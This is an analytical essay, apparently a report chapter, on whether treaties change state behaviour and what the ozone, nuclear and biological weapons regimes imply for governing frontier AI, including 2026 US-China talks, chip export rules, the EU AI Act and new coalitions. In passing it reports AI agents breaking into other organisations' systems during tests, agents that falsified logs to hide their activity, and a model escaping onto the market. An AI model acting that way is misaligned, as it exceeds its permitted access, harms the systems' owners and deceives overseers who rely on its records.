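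In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but deny that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary. They argue that states choose treaties they can keep, much as a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The important measure is therefore a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

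Their model shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. A cut of 5 per cent holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. As the cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

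This leaves the question of how much any given treaty changed. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined Article VIII of the treaty behind the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which commits states to let payments for trade and similar transactions cross their borders freely. The IMF neither rewards states for signing nor punishes those that don't. From 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for non-signatories. Signing therefore appears to have had an enormous effect, even though the commitment carried no penalty.

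Much of the compliance with the IMF commitment not to restrict payments came before states signed it. Among states that later signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signature, because the IMF encourages a country to sign once it has removed its restrictions. Governments that care more about open markets are also more likely both to sign and to comply. Nobody can measure that attitude directly, so von Stein corrected for it statistically and concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

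Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can attract governments already willing to comply and also keep them complying when they are tempted to stop. A government may even remove restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for that change. They also fault von Stein's statistics. Simmons had originally estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, and they put von Stein's corrected figure at 13. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, their results were close to the original estimate. The unenforced promise therefore probably did change behaviour, though by much less than the raw gap of 50 points suggests.

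In other areas, too, it is hard to tell whether treaties changed what states did. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that improvements after states ratify human rights treaties may simply continue long-term trends. Hoffman's team found larger effects at signature than at ratification, and none when treaties took legal force. Hoffman attributes this to persuasion during negotiations, but the same pattern would appear if governments signed only after deciding to change.

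A cap on AI training would raise this problem in an extreme form. Most countries have no developer near the proposed limits, so they could sign without changing anything they do. If a hundred of them signed, all would comply from the first day, but their compliance would not stop any training runs.

### The ozone layer

In September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. They agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and in 2010 for poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and use of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 98 per cent.

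The Montreal Protocol gave states a strong reason to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and the ban later extended to products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose suppliers and customers as membership grew. Members rarely had to carry out this threat, as one would expect if it was effective.

Poorer countries also received money. China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since received more than 4 billion dollars. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) found that promises of assistance substantially increase participation across environmental treaties.

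Cutting CFC use was also fairly cheap. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and it wanted any rule to bind its foreign competitors as well as American firms. According to Barrett, every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one, because its own benefit was so much larger than the cost. Those countries therefore had little reason to free ride. It was harder to bring in poorer countries and to keep production from moving to states outside the treaty.

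The breaches support both sides of the compliance dispute. Russia missed the 1996 deadline during an economic collapse, and the other members responded much as the Chayeses would have recommended, with money to close its factories and limits on its CFC exports. Russia stopped production around the end of 2000. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, so nobody needed permission to inspect a factory. Factories there were making the gas illegally because it was cheap, so more technical advice would not have helped. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell back.

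Barrett observed in 1998 that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change copied many features of the Montreal Protocol but left out its trade measures against non-members. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them today. The most obvious possible explanation for this slow spread is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. All but a handful of states belong to it. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

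The states that most wanted a bomb, however, were free to stay out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a weapon in October 2006. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, even after it has used its membership to acquire reactors and expertise.

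Many of the countries included in Kennedy's numbers had reasons other than the treaty to give up or avoid nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes and could threaten to withdraw its support if they refused. South Africa built six weapons, dismantled them as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, and joined the treaty only in 1991. Kennedy was also warning of a possibility, so the gap between his 25 and today's nine cannot measure what the treaty achieved.

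The NPT's most plausible independent effect is reassurance. Two neighbours that would both prefer to have no bomb may each start building one for fear that the other already has. Inspections can calm that fear. Argentina and Brazil, which had both pursued sensitive nuclear work, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and joined the NPT later in the decade. Each needed good evidence that the other had stopped, but neither had to punish the other.

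That evidence has sometimes been poor. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at sites next to ones they had visited. The IAEA had been checking only the material that Iraq declared. In 1997 it adopted a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites, but states can decline to sign it.

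Enforcement beyond inspections has mostly come from powerful states acting on their own. The IAEA can report a violator to the United Nations Security Council, where five nuclear powers hold a veto. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined just over a week later. The "Protective Actions" in the MIRI draft therefore have a precedent, but only against a country without nuclear weapons.

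### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, could veto any action.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected otherwise but could not prove it. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after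 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

The United States did give up its biological weapons, but President Nixon had announced that decision in 1969, before the convention existed. The treaty therefore committed the United States to something it had already decided to do, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union. It didn't reassure the Soviets either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

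Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would miss violators and expose American companies' trade secrets. The first objection has some merit, since the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small laboratory looks like any other.

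The convention has aged well as a legal text because it bans a purpose and does not list organisms or methods. It never mentions synthetic biology, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that lawyers generally apply international rules to new technology. Inspectors can check compliance with a cap on the computing power used for AI, but better algorithms will make the cap obsolete. A ban on building superintelligence would stay up to date because, like the convention, it would prohibit a purpose, but inspectors cannot observe a purpose.

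No government today openly claims a right to biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention probably helped make them disreputable. Its effect is hard to judge because armies already had doubts about a weapon that could infect their own soldiers.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examines a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad. Four years after the code's adoption, most of the people consulted in four rich countries said that it had led to no significant change in policy. The paper draws on earlier work by Hoffman and Røttingen, who propose three conditions under which an agreement works: incentives that suit the participants, institutions that promote compliance or penalise departures, and well-funded groups that push for action. The ozone treaty met all three.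 Judging by the nuclear record, rivals must also be able to check on each other.

Frontier AI most resembles the ozone case in what states would lose by staying outside a treaty. Belfield's chip embargo would limit exports to states that comply, much as the Montreal Protocol limited trade in CFCs to its members. That could persuade the Gulf states or India to join, since they want chips they cannot make, but it would put far less pressure on China and the United States.

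Frontier AI developers mostly lack cheap substitutes. DuPont could sell a different chemical for the same refrigerator, but a developer that stops at today's level has no equally profitable product to offer instead of a more capable model. Developers would lose less under narrower rules. A company that blocks help with biological weapons, for example, can still sell nearly everything else the model does. A developer whose own government already regulates it may also have DuPont's reason to support an international rule, which is that the rule would bind its competitors too.

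Whether states can detect violations depends on the activity. Giant data centres, like nuclear plants, are hard to hide, while small clusters and research on algorithms are as easy to conceal as work in a biology laboratory. AI has no equivalent of the air samples that exposed the CFC factories, since a secret training run leaves no trace that a neighbour can measure from across the border. A government that wants a weak treaty to work would do best to begin with the activities that are hardest to hide.

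Money would help with the breaches the Chayeses had in mind. A country that has promised to inspect its data centres but lacks engineers could use a fund like the ozone treaty's. But the United States and China have the engineers, and no plausible payment would persuade either to give up a lead it considers vital.

They might still hold back for the same reason as Argentina and Brazil, if each would prefer a slower pace and continues mainly because it fears the other. Barrett's model offers some encouragement, since two identical players in it can always sustain full cooperation, however much is at stake. But he assumes that each can see what the other does and that no third country can take up the work they have stopped.

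## The United States-China talks on AI in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. If the two countries ever agreed to hold back on AI, as Argentina and Brazil did on nuclear weapons, the agreement would probably begin at meetings like these. So far the summits have led to a forum for talks about AI, a plan for a channel to report incidents, and a spoken understanding about military decisions. None of the announced results limits how either country builds frontier AI.

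### What the three summits produced

The Beijing summit seems to have done the least for AI. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind, and the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure what the new consultation channels would achieve. In July Reuters reported plans for an official dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators attributed the American interest to fear of China's progress, days after the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's founding agreement was signed.

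The White House announced that the September summit had produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI and does not mean superintelligence in the MIRI draft's sense. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

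The boldest claim about the talks came the day after the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, recounted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions" and the launch of a "major military operation". The first version would cover every target that a drone selects, and the others perhaps only the decision to start an attack. According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so none settles which version he meant. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times (2026),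 Xi made the much more general statement that AI should always remain under human control.

Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds would still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. The Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower, but the White House did publish it.

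Trump also told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He did not say which guardrails. The declaration both men issued with President Putin that day dealt with nuclear war, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. AI is not among the commitments listed in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026).

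Wider rules look even less likely. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he calls "almost completely good", though he added in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". A bilateral channel fits that position because it creates no international regulator and leaves American companies free to build what they like.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI just before the Washington summit, and the promise of a "next" exchange suggests that both governments count this as the first. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech about a week before Shenzhen, said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the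 channel, so it was probably unfinished. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Press accounts of Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation about AI but no separate session of officials, though officials could have met without publicity.

As of early December, a fourth meeting was still to come, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). New technologies are one of the summit's official themes, but trade may take up most of the presidents' time. The two countries' tariff truce runs out on 10 January, and they have not finished planned tariff cuts on about 30 billion dollars of each other's goods.

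### How a channel can lower risk without enforcement

Suppose that an AI agent from an American company breaks into the computers of a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials have to work out whether they are looking at an accident or an attack, and may retaliate if they guess wrong. A prompt warning from Washington could change their estimate. Say, with invented numbers, that they would otherwise put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. They also believe that the American government would send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents but after only 20 per cent of attacks, as a cover story. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack once a warning has arrived is

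(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.10.

The warning therefore lowers their suspicion from 30 to 10 per cent. If no warning comes, their suspicion rises to 63 per cent by the same calculation. Silence arouses more suspicion once a channel exists, so a channel that officials seldom use could do harm.

If an attacker would always send a cover story, a warning would leave the Chinese officials' estimate unchanged at 35 per cent. A warning is more convincing if it includes details an attacker would want to withhold, such as the addresses of the affected machines and instructions for shutting the agent out. These details also help the victim limit the damage, even when nobody suspects an attack.

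The channel resembles a self-enforcing agreement in that both governments do better by using it, so no court has to compel them. A government whose company has caused an accident wants to avoid retaliation, and its rival wants the information. The main drawback is that a useful warning may reveal a weakness in a company's security or a secret about its model. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel could survive periods of tension, but that this would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

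A channel mainly lowers the chance that an accident turns into a conflict, and does much less about the accident itself. If an AI system had escaped everyone's control, a warning would help only if somebody could still stop it.

### What the channel still lacks

Neither government has said what counts as an incident, or how serious one must be before it would tell the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted both gaps in September. Specialists have since given VOA quite different answers. Triolo expects a warning whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would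 include accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows why the choice of trigger matters. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning as soon as the American side learned of the intrusion. Chan's might not have required one unless the intrusion did serious harm. A low threshold reveals problems early but requires each side to admit many small failures, some of them embarrassing. With a high threshold, the warning may come after the victim has already decided that it is under attack.

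Both governments also depend on their companies to tell them about serious incidents. Triolo thinks each would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report these incidents, and technical staff to assess the reports. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too long when a misunderstanding could escalate overnight, and the state office does not handle diplomacy with China. Even a quick report may be inaccurate, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

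### Comparison with the 1963 hotline

Some commentators have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to connect their capitals directly, by teleprinter rather than telephone, so that each side had a written text to translate and consider. The agreement did not define a crisis or require either side to send a message.

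The hotline still proved useful. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that aircraft leaving an American carrier were on their way to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. The message worked without a definition or threshold because Johnson knew what his own forces were doing and could see how Moscow might misread it.

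An American president may not know what a company's AI agent is doing, and the company may not know either. The US-Soviet hotline could rely on the judgement of leaders who commanded the weapons, but someone has to find an AI incident before leaders can use a channel to discuss it. A closer model than the hotline is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. It took them eight years after setting up the hotline to agree on cases in which they had to use it, and a possible nuclear detonation is much easier to define than a serious AI incident.

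A channel also works only if both governments are willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Soviet leaders had come to see the hotline as protection for themselves, but Chinese officials have tended to withhold contact when they are angry. In a dispute over Taiwan or chips, they could stop answering an AI channel just when it was needed.

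### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that restrains Chinese AI developers without China's consent. It took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American law already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to prevent this.

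A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a company based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries. TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

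On the MIRI drafters' assumptions, 750 H100s would pass the drafters' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days but would need more than four years to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese company that stays below the limit can train a sizeable model but cannot compete at the frontier. It could perhaps rent more chips by using several unconnected data centres, since the limit applies to one site or to linked sites. This would be more useful for running finished models than for training a large new one, which requires fast links between the chips.

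The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres. Operators that serve restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or face being cut off from future exports. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers, and if an operator will not provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

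The rule may not survive in its current form. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and it had backed a bill to give it that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this history. It also cites BIS's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule as evidence of a split inside the government. The Treasury secretary also pushed for the incident channel.

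### Whether chip controls help or hinder an agreement

Export controls let the United States apply pressure through a handful of suppliers without a treaty, Chinese consent or inspections inside China. The new customer records could also help inspectors under a later treaty, who would need to know who uses large amounts of computing power. The controls also give Washington something to offer in return for safety rules, as in Belfield's plan.

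But the American controls give Chinese developers no reason to hold back on frontier AI if they expect to face the same controls either way. Bessent has tied the controls to keeping the American lead, and no American official has publicly offered to relax them if China accepts limits on frontier AI.

The controls may also reduce American leverage over time. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few chips even of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced model they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, but every chip it makes for itself weakens a future threat to withhold American ones. Inspectors would also find it harder to track chips from a Chinese factory than from TSMC's.

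The Shenzhen summit is a small test of whether controls drive China away from talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet Xi still gave Trump an exceptionally warm welcome, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggests this is because China wants to stop the controls from escalating and sees Trump as its best hope. Pressure of this kind can keep China in talks, although China has so far been asked for very little that it would mind giving.

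The chip dispute is probably a manageable problem for an incident channel, because each side benefits from warnings whatever it thinks of the other's trade policy. A joint limit on frontier AI would be harder to agree on. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows.

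### Who would lose more from a slowdown

Barrett's encouraging result for two players rests on the assumption that they are identical. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that the United States and China are not. In 80,000 Hours' *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), he says a slowdown on equal terms would hurt the United States far more. American strategy, in his view, is a leveraged bet on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. China is catching up in making chips and in spreading AI through its economy, and it could keep doing both while frontier development paused.

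Suppose, using invented figures, that American companies are six months ahead in models and four years ahead in chips. A three-year halt to frontier training would freeze the lead in models, but Chinese engineers might halve the lead in chips in the meantime. When training resumed, the United States would have a smaller chip advantage and would have lost three years of using the larger one to build better models. Leicht concludes that American agreement to a pause is nearly impossible, and that getting China to make concessions to offset this loss would be even harder.

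However, the terms could differ between the two countries and cover more than training. The MIRI draft would also track new chips and restrict research into better ones, which would slow China's progress in the area where Leicht expects it to gain. China would then give up more, so his doubt about concessions applies directly to this proposal. The two governments already bargain over restrictions. For example, China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. But this is only modest evidence that China would accept the larger bargain, because a government can reimpose an export ban within days but cannot recover lost years of chip development.

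How much the United States would lose also depends on the size of its lead in chips. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind, a slowdown of two or three years would leave much of that lead intact. If China is catching up quickly, the lead will not last long even without a slowdown. Leicht could reply that a short lead might still be decisive if AI systems soon begin to improve themselves. But that is also when advocates of a treaty most fear a loss of control.

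A government can benefit from a slowdown even if it loses ground to a rival. If the United States would lose 10 units of advantage from a slowdown and 1,000 from a catastrophe, the slowdown is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. China's gain affects this calculation only if Washington counts it as a further loss, which it probably would. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous frontier AI is. A president who calls the technology "almost completely good" is unlikely to think that a slowdown would reduce the risk by that much.

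Leicht prefers a narrower rule that would ban closed loops of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which develop better ones in turn. His reason is that governments have almost no means of monitoring loops that run ever faster. This rule is more precise than a ban on superintelligence and would not affect ordinary products. But it would probably bind American companies first, since they are ahead, so his objection to an equal slowdown also applies to it. Each government would also have to know how its companies use AI inside their own research departments, which incident reporting alone would not provide.

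## Rules that cover only part of frontier AI: the EU law and the coalitions of 2026

A joint limit on frontier AI would need the United States and China to agree to it, and neither has. Some governments have started partial governance anyway. The European Union has a binding law, 20 countries have backed a call for more oversight, and China has founded its own organisation.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

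The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Every provider must document its model and summarise its training data. The law adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such risk. This threshold lies between MIRI's cap and Belfield's reporting threshold, and the law allows companies to exceed it. A company that does so must test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission.

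The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) writes that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

A hypothetical company with a turnover of 40 billion euros could be fined at most 1.2 billion. If the AI Office caught half of all violations, the expected fine would be at most 600 million. That is little for a company in a race where a single training run could one day require 100 billion dollars, according to a projection by OpenAI's chief executive cited by Chatham House, a London think tank. Exclusion from the market is a much stronger threat. If the company earned a quarter of its turnover in Europe, it would lose 10 billion euros a year. But European firms would lose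 access to the model too, so the Commission has reason to hesitate.

So far the AI Office has only asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the office had questioned companies about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, because agents from both had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. The office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to the Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

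On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies file incident reports, but that these don't give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, say formal investigations may follow in December or January. These could worsen relations with Washington, since Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

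It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents. It largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions, and Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that specialists therefore doubt that it applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he says happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the law applies to a dangerous test only after the test has gone wrong, and a court may have to decide whether it applies even then.

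This gap matters more than where a developer is based, because the duties apply to the product. A developer cannot avoid them by moving its offices from Paris to San Francisco, but it can by keeping a model out of Europe, or perhaps by using it only inside the company, for instance to speed up its own AI research. Anyone who fears self-improving AI would worry most about models used that way.

Supporters of the law also hoped that other countries would copy it, as many copied the EU's data protection rules. Chatham House finds that this "Brussels effect" has not yet appeared in AI. Many of the countries likely to copy the law have turned away from hard regulation or towards direct arrangements with the United States or China. European influence over frontier AI therefore depends mostly on companies wanting to sell in Europe.

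### The coalitions of September and November

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered at the United Nations, President Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The text published by the President of Finland has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, though press reports often refer to 22 countries. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

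They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

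The call creates no duty to do any of this. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that it sets no thresholds and establishes no agency. Its organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb personally favours a body like the IAEA but left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the United Nations. This is roughly what Barrett's theory predicts, because a text meant to attract the United States and China later cannot demand much now.

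The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch. Most frontier AI developers are therefore based in countries that did not sign.

A second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, avoided this problem by inviting the companies themselves. It came out of a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November. Ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only six states signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had already backed the September call.

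According to the summary in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The signatories also promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which they have yet to write, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Nobody has said who would check these promises or what would happen to a company that broke them. The French safety group CeSIA complains that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and the text sets no shared limit on risk.

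### China's organisation

China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026 to approach AI governance from the viewpoint of the Global South, according to *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026). Görgen, a Brazilian government specialist, argues that institutions created only in Washington and allied capitals would leave poorer countries with the burdens of AI while others get the benefits.

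WAICO has one advantage over the European-led coalitions because China, its main founder, hosts frontier developers. If China applied WAICO's standards to its own companies, the standards would cover developers that have signed nothing in Paris. But Görgen's account of the launch mentions no duties for developers, and an organisation that mainly shares technology would spread AI without making it safer.

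India has stayed out of both WAICO and the September call. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* attributes the first decision to mutual distrust between India and China, and the second to India's wish to keep its options open. Other countries may find it harder to avoid choosing. If WAICO and the European-led group wrote different tests, a developer could pass whichever was easier and advertise the result. Agreeing on even a few tests would make this harder, without requiring either side to join the other's organisation.

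### A treaty among middle powers

Under one proposal, the middle powers would sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence without waiting for either superpower. They would then press every other country to accept a verification system, such as the one Scher and colleagues set out in their draft articles on training limits, chips and research. The proposal rests on the view that a country without a frontier developer otherwise has to attach itself to a superpower and hope that the winner of the race will respect its sovereignty.

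Members would put pressure on outsiders mainly through trade. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. An outsider that continued dangerous research would face targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, then complete economic isolation. The treaty would set in advance which act triggers which penalty. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the target could not single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

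The agreement would not take effect until its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. This protects early signatories, who would otherwise bear the costs of sanctions while being too small to change anyone's behaviour. The 20 countries behind the September call have roughly 15 per cent of world output but only about 6 per cent of its population. Adding India alone would raise the population share above 20 per cent. Without India, reaching that share would take something like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh together.

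Once the treaty is in force, its drafters expect it to grow as the ozone agreement did. Each new member adds to the disadvantages of staying out, until one superpower joins and the other risks isolation. The MIRI Technical Governance Team similarly argues about its own draft that a coalition can succeed without worldwide membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

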